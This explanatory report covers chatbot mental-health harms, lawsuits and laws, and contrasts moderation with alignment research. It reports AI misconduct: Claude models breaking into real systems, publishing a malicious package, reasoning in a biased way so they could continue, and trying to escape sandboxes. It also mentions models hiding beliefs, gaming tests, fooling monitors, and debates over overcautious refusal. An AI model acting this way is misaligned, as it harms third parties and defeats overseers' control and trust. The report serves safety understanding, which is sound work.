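Many similar cases have followed. By February 2026, a court had coordinated some of them into a single California proceeding. That June, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

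### Delusions and dependence

People at risk of suicide often write things that signal danger, but a delusion can sound like an exciting idea. Someone who believes he has discovered a secret code may write cheerfully for hours, and a chatbot that responds enthusiastically breaks no obvious rule. The main danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's welfare. A sycophantic chatbot can keep agreeing at any hour, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or object.

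Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The dispute is about whether the chatbot made his existing illness worse.

To test its models for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, Anthropic has one Claude model act out a worrying situation over dozens of exchanges while another grades the replies. Its late 2025 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on both. They did much worse when they took over a real conversation that might already have turned sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10 percent of those conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which some users found excessive, and had reduced that tendency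 in Opus. The company can therefore make a model challenge people more often, but doing so makes it somewhat less warm.

Emotional dependence is harder to define, since enjoying a chatbot's company isn't a symptom. OpenAI looks for attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, ChatGPT should reply kindly that it can add to what people offer but not replace them, and ask what makes it easier to talk to. That question may be useful, but it also invites the user to keep chatting.

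### Do chatbots make people ill, or do ill people use chatbots?

ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, so every week some of them will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and some of those people will have discussed suicide with the chatbot first. Even if a lawsuit or case report shows that a chatbot said something dangerous shortly before a death, that doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

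Health records give a less selective picture. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen et al., 2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. It identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, because the search could only find cases where clinicians learned about the chatbot use and recorded it. The notes also described patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness. All the patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the study provides little evidence about whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic.

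*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and found that those who used AI every day had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. It is hard to tell from a survey whether daily use lowers people's mood or people who feel low use AI more.

In a randomized trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so, like a survey, the trial can't show that heavier use caused these outcomes. The conditions they assigned, such as voice or text, had smaller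 and less consistent effects. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is worse than not using one.

There is also good evidence that some chatbots help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, which specialists had built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, participants with depression in the Therabot group had improved by about 6 points on a standard scale, compared with fewer than 3 on the waiting list. However, staff monitored Therabot's messages, which nobody does for most ChatGPT conversations. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing.

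The evidence makes it likely that chatbots worsen some crises, particularly delusions in people who are already ill, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to be unsafe. But when a company introduces a safeguard gradually, it could compare users who have it with similar users who don't have it yet, and let outside researchers check the results.

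### Refuse, refer or keep talking?

Clinicians broadly agree that a chatbot shouldn't give a suicidal person instructions for ending their life, but they disagree about what it should do after refusing and how cautious it should be with questions that are less obviously dangerous.

In August 2025, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, published a study of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk. The chatbots generally refused the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still do harm, Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and co-author, did not want companies to respond by refusing every question that mentions suicide. He was also unhappy with chatbots that only give a hotline number and leave the person to deal with the problem. He pointed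 out that doctors have a duty to intervene if they believe a patient is at high risk, which chatbots do not have.

Referral has more support than refusal, because a helpline connects the user to a trained person. Anthropic, drawing on ThroughLine's advice, tells users that studies consistently find crisis counseling reduces distress. But some people distrust these services or fear that a call will bring the police. Anthropic's experts now count it as a fault if Claude promises that a crisis line will never contact emergency services, since that may be untrue, or if it validates a user's fear of seeking help. Claude therefore has to be honest that a crisis line may contact emergency services, without discouraging the person from calling.

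The case for continuing the conversation is that isolation is part of the danger, and a person who feels heard may become calmer. Anthropic's protocol relies on this reasoning. But Raine's parents allege that a sympathetic, always-available chatbot came to replace the people who might have helped him. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) compared chatbots' replies with therapists' guidelines. It found that models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, and argued that a therapeutic relationship needs a human with something at stake. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with teen accounts and praised its crisis features, but still advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

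These positions differ less than they seem to if the purpose of talking is to connect the person with other people. A chatbot can withhold dangerous details, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and stay in the conversation while the person calls a friend or a helpline. Offering sympathy for four hours a day with no one else involved is very different.

Chatbots have often suggested a harmless but uncomfortable sensation, such as holding ice, as a substitute for self-harm. Anthropic now discourages this because clinicians disagree about it and research has not shown that it meaningfully reduces self-harm. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, even when the user says so or the rest of the reply urges them to stop. A therapist might acknowledge this to earn a patient's trust, but the therapist can then watch how the patient reacts and see them again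 the following week, which Claude can't do.

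## How does moderation differ from alignment research?

Moderators judge whether the use of a product, or the material it produces, causes harm that a policy forbids, while alignment researchers study whether the system itself pursues what people intend. A moderator can often settle a case by reading the conversation and looking at its consequences. An alignment researcher also needs to know why the model replied as it did, because the same cause could produce worse behavior elsewhere.

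Many people use "alignment" more loosely. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, separates getting a language model to do what we want from getting it to "want to do what we want". A model can fail to do what we want simply because it lacks the knowledge or ability. For example, a chatbot might give a voter the wrong registration deadline because it had no way of knowing the right one, which would not be a problem with its aims.

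### An obedient model and a polite one

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for 200 love letters from an engineer on an oil rig, each adapted to a different victim, and the chatbot writes them well. Moderation has failed, even though the chatbot did exactly what its user intended. With users like this, a model becomes more dangerous as it becomes more obedient. Trust and safety teams spend much of their time on such threats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, scams and influence campaigns.

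The developer could object that it meant the chatbot to refuse, so the chatbot was not aligned with the developer. The objection is fair, because the definition's phrase "what people intend" doesn't specify which people. OpenAI's chain of command is one attempt to specify them. But if a developer never tried to make its model refuse fraud, the model could satisfy both the developer and the user while the victims lost their savings.

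Suppose a coding assistant is courteous, declines every forbidden request and never triggers a content filter. In training it learned that passing tests earns rewards, so when it expects nobody to look, it changes the tests instead of fixing the program. Moderation has worked as intended, but the company still can't rely on the assistant.

Researchers have found real, if milder, examples of things that models don't disclose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One language model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to be informative. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6,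 the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

That is an undisclosed belief rather than a secret aim, but it still matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere. The descriptions can also be wrong, since training rewards reconstruction and only indirectly rewards truth, if at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

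### Threat, time, evidence, tools and trust

| | Moderation | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | People who misuse the product, and replies that hurt users | The system's own aims and conduct |
| Time horizon | Harm happening now | Today's models and far more capable future ones |
| Evidence | Flags, complaints, bans, and test scores against a policy | Experiments on why a model acted, including its reasoning and internal activity |
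| Typical tools | Usage policies, classifiers, account bans, referrals to help | Training methods, simulated temptations, interpretability |
| Is the model trusted? | Largely, as a fallible tool that can even do the moderating | No, because its account of itself may be wrong |

Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, distinguishes misuse from alignment problems mainly by who causes the harm. In misuse, a person causes harm using AI as a tool, while in alignment problems the AI system itself causes it. The lecture describes misuse as a present problem and alignment problems as "years to decades" away.

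That timeline is now out of date. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) and worried mainly about later ones. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing serious misalignment in models it had already released. Hubinger's larger worry about future systems stands, but misalignment is already a problem in current ones.

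Moderation and alignment research differ more fundamentally in the evidence available to them. A trust and safety team has millions of flagged messages and can estimate its error rate by having people read a sample. Reading a sample of a model's replies won't reveal an aim that affects them only in rare circumstances. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls this the assurance problem, which is whether a developer that had succeeded in aligning a model could tell that it had. The essay suggests that this may be much harder than alignment itself, and that companies that call a model aligned mean only that it seems aligned to them.

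### A jailbreak, a flattered user and a learned refusal

A jailbreak that produces a forbidden answer is a moderation failure. Stamos classifies jailbreaks separately, as AI security, because an outsider is manipulating the model. It is less clear whether alignment has also failed. The model may have followed instructions it should have given lower priority, which suggests poor judgment about authority rather than a hostile aim. A filter that blocks the reply solves the moderation problem without changing the model.

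Dividing the work by who is at fault works less well when a chatbot agrees with a man that he has found a secret code. He isn't misusing the product, and nobody is attacking it. If people reward agreeable answers during training, the model becomes more agreeable, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025. The cause is therefore an alignment problem, but the trust and safety team encounters it as a user in crisis. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes a system that behaves as intended from one that acts in accordance with a person's values. The man wants to hear that he is right, so a chatbot that tells him so does what he intends but works against almost everything else he cares about.

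A moderator can count a refusal that a model learned in training as a success, because the dangerous instructions never reached the user. But the model may have refused for the wrong reason, such as reacting only to the word "bomb". So although its refusal rate is good evidence that it complies with a policy, alignment researchers can't rely on it to predict what the model would do without supervision.

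### When Claude broke into real systems

The incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' computers began as security exercises. In each one, Claude had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had left it connected through a configuration mistake. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic counts four incidents, made up of seven test runs that each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

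In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it had reached a complete replica. Much later, it realized its mistake and stopped.

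When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September its view had changed, and it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

To test what the models said about themselves, Anthropic restarted them partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual results without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognize a real system. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily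 when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning, and had been reckless about the consequences. The experiments with altered evidence support this conclusion well. The readings of the model's internal activity are weaker evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges.

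By contrast, clues that the attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed, so its main fault was failing to check for authorization. The research model's decision to stop offers little reassurance, because it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time when restarted from the same point.

None of the models pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. They therefore resemble the fraudster's obedient chatbot more than the polite one with undisclosed aims, although the people giving the orders here had no criminal purpose. The configuration mistake explains how the models got out but not why they carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate UK government test in which staff had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorized actions.

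Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior. The models also thought the setting was fake, and this time they were right.

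### Would the product's safeguards have helped?

Anthropic ran its ordinary safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against hacking requests would have blocked all three within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong. The instructions triggered the classifiers because they described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40 percent of the turns, including many from before the models reached the internet.

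So moderation would have prevented the harm without detecting the misconduct. It would have stopped a properly isolated exercise just as quickly, which is why Anthropic turns these classifiers off for such tests. A filter that blocks a whole subject can be very effective, but its success doesn't show how the model would have behaved without it.

Another monitor reviewed Mythos 5's actions afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of them, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. More context usually helps a moderator reading a chat, but here the extra context came from the model being monitored.

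On the alignment side, the remedy was to change the training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model on those tasks only if it accepted failure. It trained the second without those tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

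Anthropic now calls dropping the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The company did not find a single root cause, so the missing tasks are only part of the explanation. A filter could not have made this kind of improvement, because it doesn't change how a model weighs inconvenient evidence.

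### Methods that travel both ways

Modern chatbots exist partly because alignment methods helped get models to follow everyday instructions. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate a word if a user set up a list of translations for it to continue, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Training on people's preferences between answers helped turn that kind of model into a product. Stamos now describes the same technique as the core step in safety training. When an AI compares the answers using written principles, fewer people have to read disturbing material.

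Probes can detect misuse by people, for moderation, or misbehavior by the model itself, for alignment research, and the mathematics can be nearly identical. Anthropic uses them to catch people seeking help with weapons. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that look for a model cheating to earn its training reward.

Methods also move from moderation to alignment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own agents that resembles a content moderation queue. Activation probes come first, then a model reviews what the agents did, then an investigating agent and further automated investigation follow, and finally people respond.

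Anthropic searched for further incidents in a similar way. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, or about 2 percent. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Misconduct this serious is even rarer than the harmful chats that filters look for, so false alarms are an even bigger problem.

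Trust and safety teams have long known that watching real use can reveal what tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

Interpretability research has moved toward this practical work. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how neural networks function. It now favors research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching misconduct during training and deployment (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

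Lindsey considers the work urgent mainly because reading a model's words may stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is less of a problem for moderation than for alignment research, because a dangerous recipe has to appear in the reply to be useful to the person who asked for it, while a model can cheat without ever writing down its reason.

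Methods borrowed from moderation can also backfire when applied to AI models. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the training may teach the model to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. Social networks have no close parallel, because the platform doesn't train the spammers who learn to evade its filters.

### The research communities and their quarrels

The people who work on these methods have often kept their distance from one another. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by the same author as the essay on assurance, traces some of the confusion to names. Around 2015, researchers worried about human extinction adopted the broader label "AI safety", which also covered problems such as self-driving car crashes, partly to make their own concern respectable. "Alignment" then came to mean the narrower problem of a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goals.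 More recently, a researcher told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

Alignment research's longest-running quarrel is with AI ethics, a field concerned with bias, accountability and harm to disadvantaged groups. Researchers in that field object that a focus on extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Alignment researchers often complain in return that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes an engineer can make to a model.

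Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7 percent.

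The split is real but probably less stark than these figures suggest. The study labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people more likely to get the same label. Also, 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

The study also doesn't measure trust and safety. It sorts papers into "safety", "ethics" or a mixture, and a paper on detecting toxic chats could fall into any of these. Much trust and safety work happens inside companies and never becomes a conference paper. The evidence about that field is more impressionistic. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 experts, describes persistent divisions between trust and safety and responsible AI, a neighboring field inside many companies. The two fields differ in their vocabulary, how they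 classify harm and their training.

### Is moderation a form of alignment work?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to treating moderation as part of alignment. Casper rejects the idea that work on preventing an AI catastrophe is separate from work on near-term problems. The case for treating moderation as applied alignment is that a chatbot developer has to get a model to follow intentions that are hard to write down, and finds out where the model failed every day, which is more often than most alignment theories are tested. The jobs also overlap. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that studies the risks of future models and also develops the persona of the current Claude.

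Moderation is easier than the broader alignment problem in one important respect, because a person can usually read a chatbot's reply and tell whether it breaks a rule. Methods that depend on this checking may stop working when models do things people can't evaluate, or when models behave well only because they recognize a test. A developer could succeed at suppressing slurs for years and get little warning of either problem.

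Casper was replying to Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, who wanted to keep alignment distinct from its near-term uses. Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious chatbots and present them as the field's great successes. People who found those chatbots annoying might then equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". Casper agreed with that much. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that loose talk of "aligned" models also makes the situation seem safer than it is. Mythos 5 is a good example, since Anthropic's audit before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

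The worry about false reassurance is justified, but it is a reason for careful labels rather than for separating moderation from alignment research. Sycophancy causes harm in ordinary conversations, so an alignment team that left those conversations to moderators would lose much of its best evidence.

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton question the focus on the model itself. François and colleagues, who include Kapoor, cite the essay to support the view that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. The best argument for this view is that whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts outside the model. The same email can be a bank's real notice or a fraudster's copy of it, and information about a toxic dose can be useful in a hospital but dangerous in a teenager's bedroom. Claude's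 break-ins also support this view, because Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented them.

Yet the choice of model made a large difference even in the same surroundings. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, which no model could finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. When a chatbot only answers questions, most of the consequences depend on what people and other software do with the answers. But an agent that works alone for 34 hours will meet situations nobody planned for, and if the outer protections fail, the result depends on what the model does next. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore more convincing for misuse than for autonomous agents.

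Others want to combine the fields rather than separate them. Vykhrest (2025), who worked in trust and safety for years, including at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that AI companies are learning as slowly as social media companies did. Platforms, for example, took years to set up a formal way to share information about terrorist content, even as it kept appearing. Vykhrest wants AI teams to include child development and mental health specialists from the start, not just for testing before a launch, and wants the people most likely to be harmed to help design the safeguards. Stamos similarly argues that the trust and safety field has decades of experience with problems AI safety researchers are "just discovering". Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programs and conferences, though for AI safety and AI ethics.

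Vykhrest accepts that alignment, interpretability and autonomous systems raise new technical problems, and experience with human abusers won't solve them. Some of that experience could mislead. For example, trust and safety staff learn to read the whole conversation before judging it, a habit that would have misled them with Mythos 5's persuasive reasoning.

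## How does moderation differ from governance, and what does the law require?

Moderation applies rules to conversations, while governance determines who sets those rules, who checks that a company follows them, and who is liable when they fail. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to die. Moderation determines whether a classifier flags the message and whether she sees a helpline number. Governance determines whether the company must have a classifier, whether outsiders can learn how often it misses such messages, and whether her parents can sue.

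### Who can stop a launch?

Some governance happens inside the company. A trust and safety team may find a serious flaw before a launch but lack the power to delay the launch. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit parent's board can hold back a model. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the committee would keep this power.

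Authority also matters in individual cases. British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge is about who decided not to call the police after the filter had worked.

A company can drop the internal rules it writes. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Public law is harder for companies to abandon, but it covers chatbots unevenly.

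### Five laws that apply to chatbots

| Law | In force since | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots, broadly defined | Suicide protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, extra protection for known minors | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | AI companions | Suicide protocol, notice at the start and every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Up to $15,000 a day, in suits by the attorney general |
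| UK Online Safety Act | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for children | Those that search the web, let users share output with others, or produce pornography | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and harm to children | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act | February 2025 for bans, August 2025 for general-purpose models, August 2026 for disclosure | Nearly all | No harmful manipulation, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, risk assessments for the most powerful models | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, less for others |
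| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 | Those that are part of an online platform or search engine | Act on reports of illegal content; the largest services must also assess and reduce wider risks | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum British penalty would be $2 billion. In New York, a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most about $5.5 million.

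The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It excludes simple voice assistants, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A chatbot can meet social needs even if its maker sells it as a study aid, so the definition could well include ChatGPT. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies still can't be sure which general-purpose chatbots it covers.

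Technology companies have strong reason to lobby over definitions like this. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they are trying to get states to write chatbot rules that exempt some key products.

SB 243 requires any company offering a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it online. These duties apply to users of all ages. For users it knows are minors, the company must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Written romantic roleplay can fall outside this rule on sexual content.

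The word "knows" matters because a company that avoids finding out its users' ages may have fewer legal duties to the younger ones. If a user who signed up for ChatGPT as a 19-year-old writes that she is 13, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI knows her age.

The break reminders missing from the Institute's tests may have violated SB 243. That depends on whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and whether several chats in a row count as one continuing interaction, and both points are open to argument.

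In Britain, a companion chatbot that talks privately with one person and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Online Safety Act as Parliament originally wrote it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. It regulates services that carry or find other people's content, so it covers images that Grok posts on X more clearly than a private conversation with a companion chatbot.

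The EU AI Act covers private conversations, but its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a developer can stay below such a threshold and still get a highly capable model by using more computing power when the model answers. Ansari also cites research finding that the Act leaves responsibility for harm after deployment substantially unresolved. A companion app built on a small model would probably escape the systemic-risk rules, but it would still have to avoid harmful manipulation and tell users that they are talking to AI.

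### What Congress has not passed

No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted on November 30, 2026. The Take It Down Act deals only with intimate images. Several broader bills are pending, but they will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January.

On June 29 the US House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. According to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the full House's first vote on children's online safety. The bill would require parental controls for chatbots and "reasonable policies" against specific harms to children online, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales.

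The Senate's rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), would impose a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, who fears that the House version would shield companies that families are already suing. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, replied that it is "a floor, not the ceiling" and lets states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care.

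The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and two bills written for chatbots on August 5, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. One of the chatbot bills, the CHATBOT Act, would require companies to set up family accounts through which parents oversee their children's chatbot use and consent to use by teenagers. Companies would also have to turn on the most protective settings by default and make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from materially assisting suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the child had a family account, notify the parent.

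The other bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a company can keep and use memories of their conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, since a chatbot that remembers past lessons is more useful for learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory would put children at risk. The committee also removed individuals' right to sue under the bill, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group.

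By mid-November, supporters of a further bill hoped to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's draft included a measure that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Two senators had just introduced another bill to stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern, told them that a right to sue means little if the case is heard in secret. An arbitration clause could weaken SB 243 in the same way, because the law's remedy is a civil suit by the injured person.

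Federal action could also remove protections. In June the White House offered to support KOSA, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas of people in exchange for Congress blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Such a deal could have overridden the California and New York laws, depending on its wording.

### Defect, negligence and deception

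Most lawsuits against chatbot companies rely on legal theories much older than chatbots. Suppose a boy dies by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. His parents could argue that the product was defective because the company designed it in an unreasonably dangerous way, such as without an age check. They could argue negligence, which means that the company caused the death by failing to take reasonable care. Or they could argue deception, if the company advertised the chatbot as safe for children when it wasn't.

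Each theory needs different evidence. A defect claim depends on the design and often on whether a safer one was practical. A negligence claim depends partly on what the company knew, so the self-harm flags that Adam Raine's parents allege would help them. A deception claim starts with what the company told the public.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of all three. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the mother's case go ahead. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. She also let claims proceed against Google, which had ties to the company and its technology.

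The decision encouraged later plaintiffs, but the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. The case then settled before a jury could weigh the evidence or an appeals court could review the reasoning. The line between design and expression is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but if a company trains a character to sound as though it loves the user, the words "I love you" are both a design choice and expression.

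Plaintiffs who win may also collect little money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and under American law a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company and leaves plaintiffs competing with other creditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney has opened the bidding for a license to the technology at $20 million and is hiring much of the staff. The product could therefore continue after the company that families sued has closed.

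### The states sue over ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

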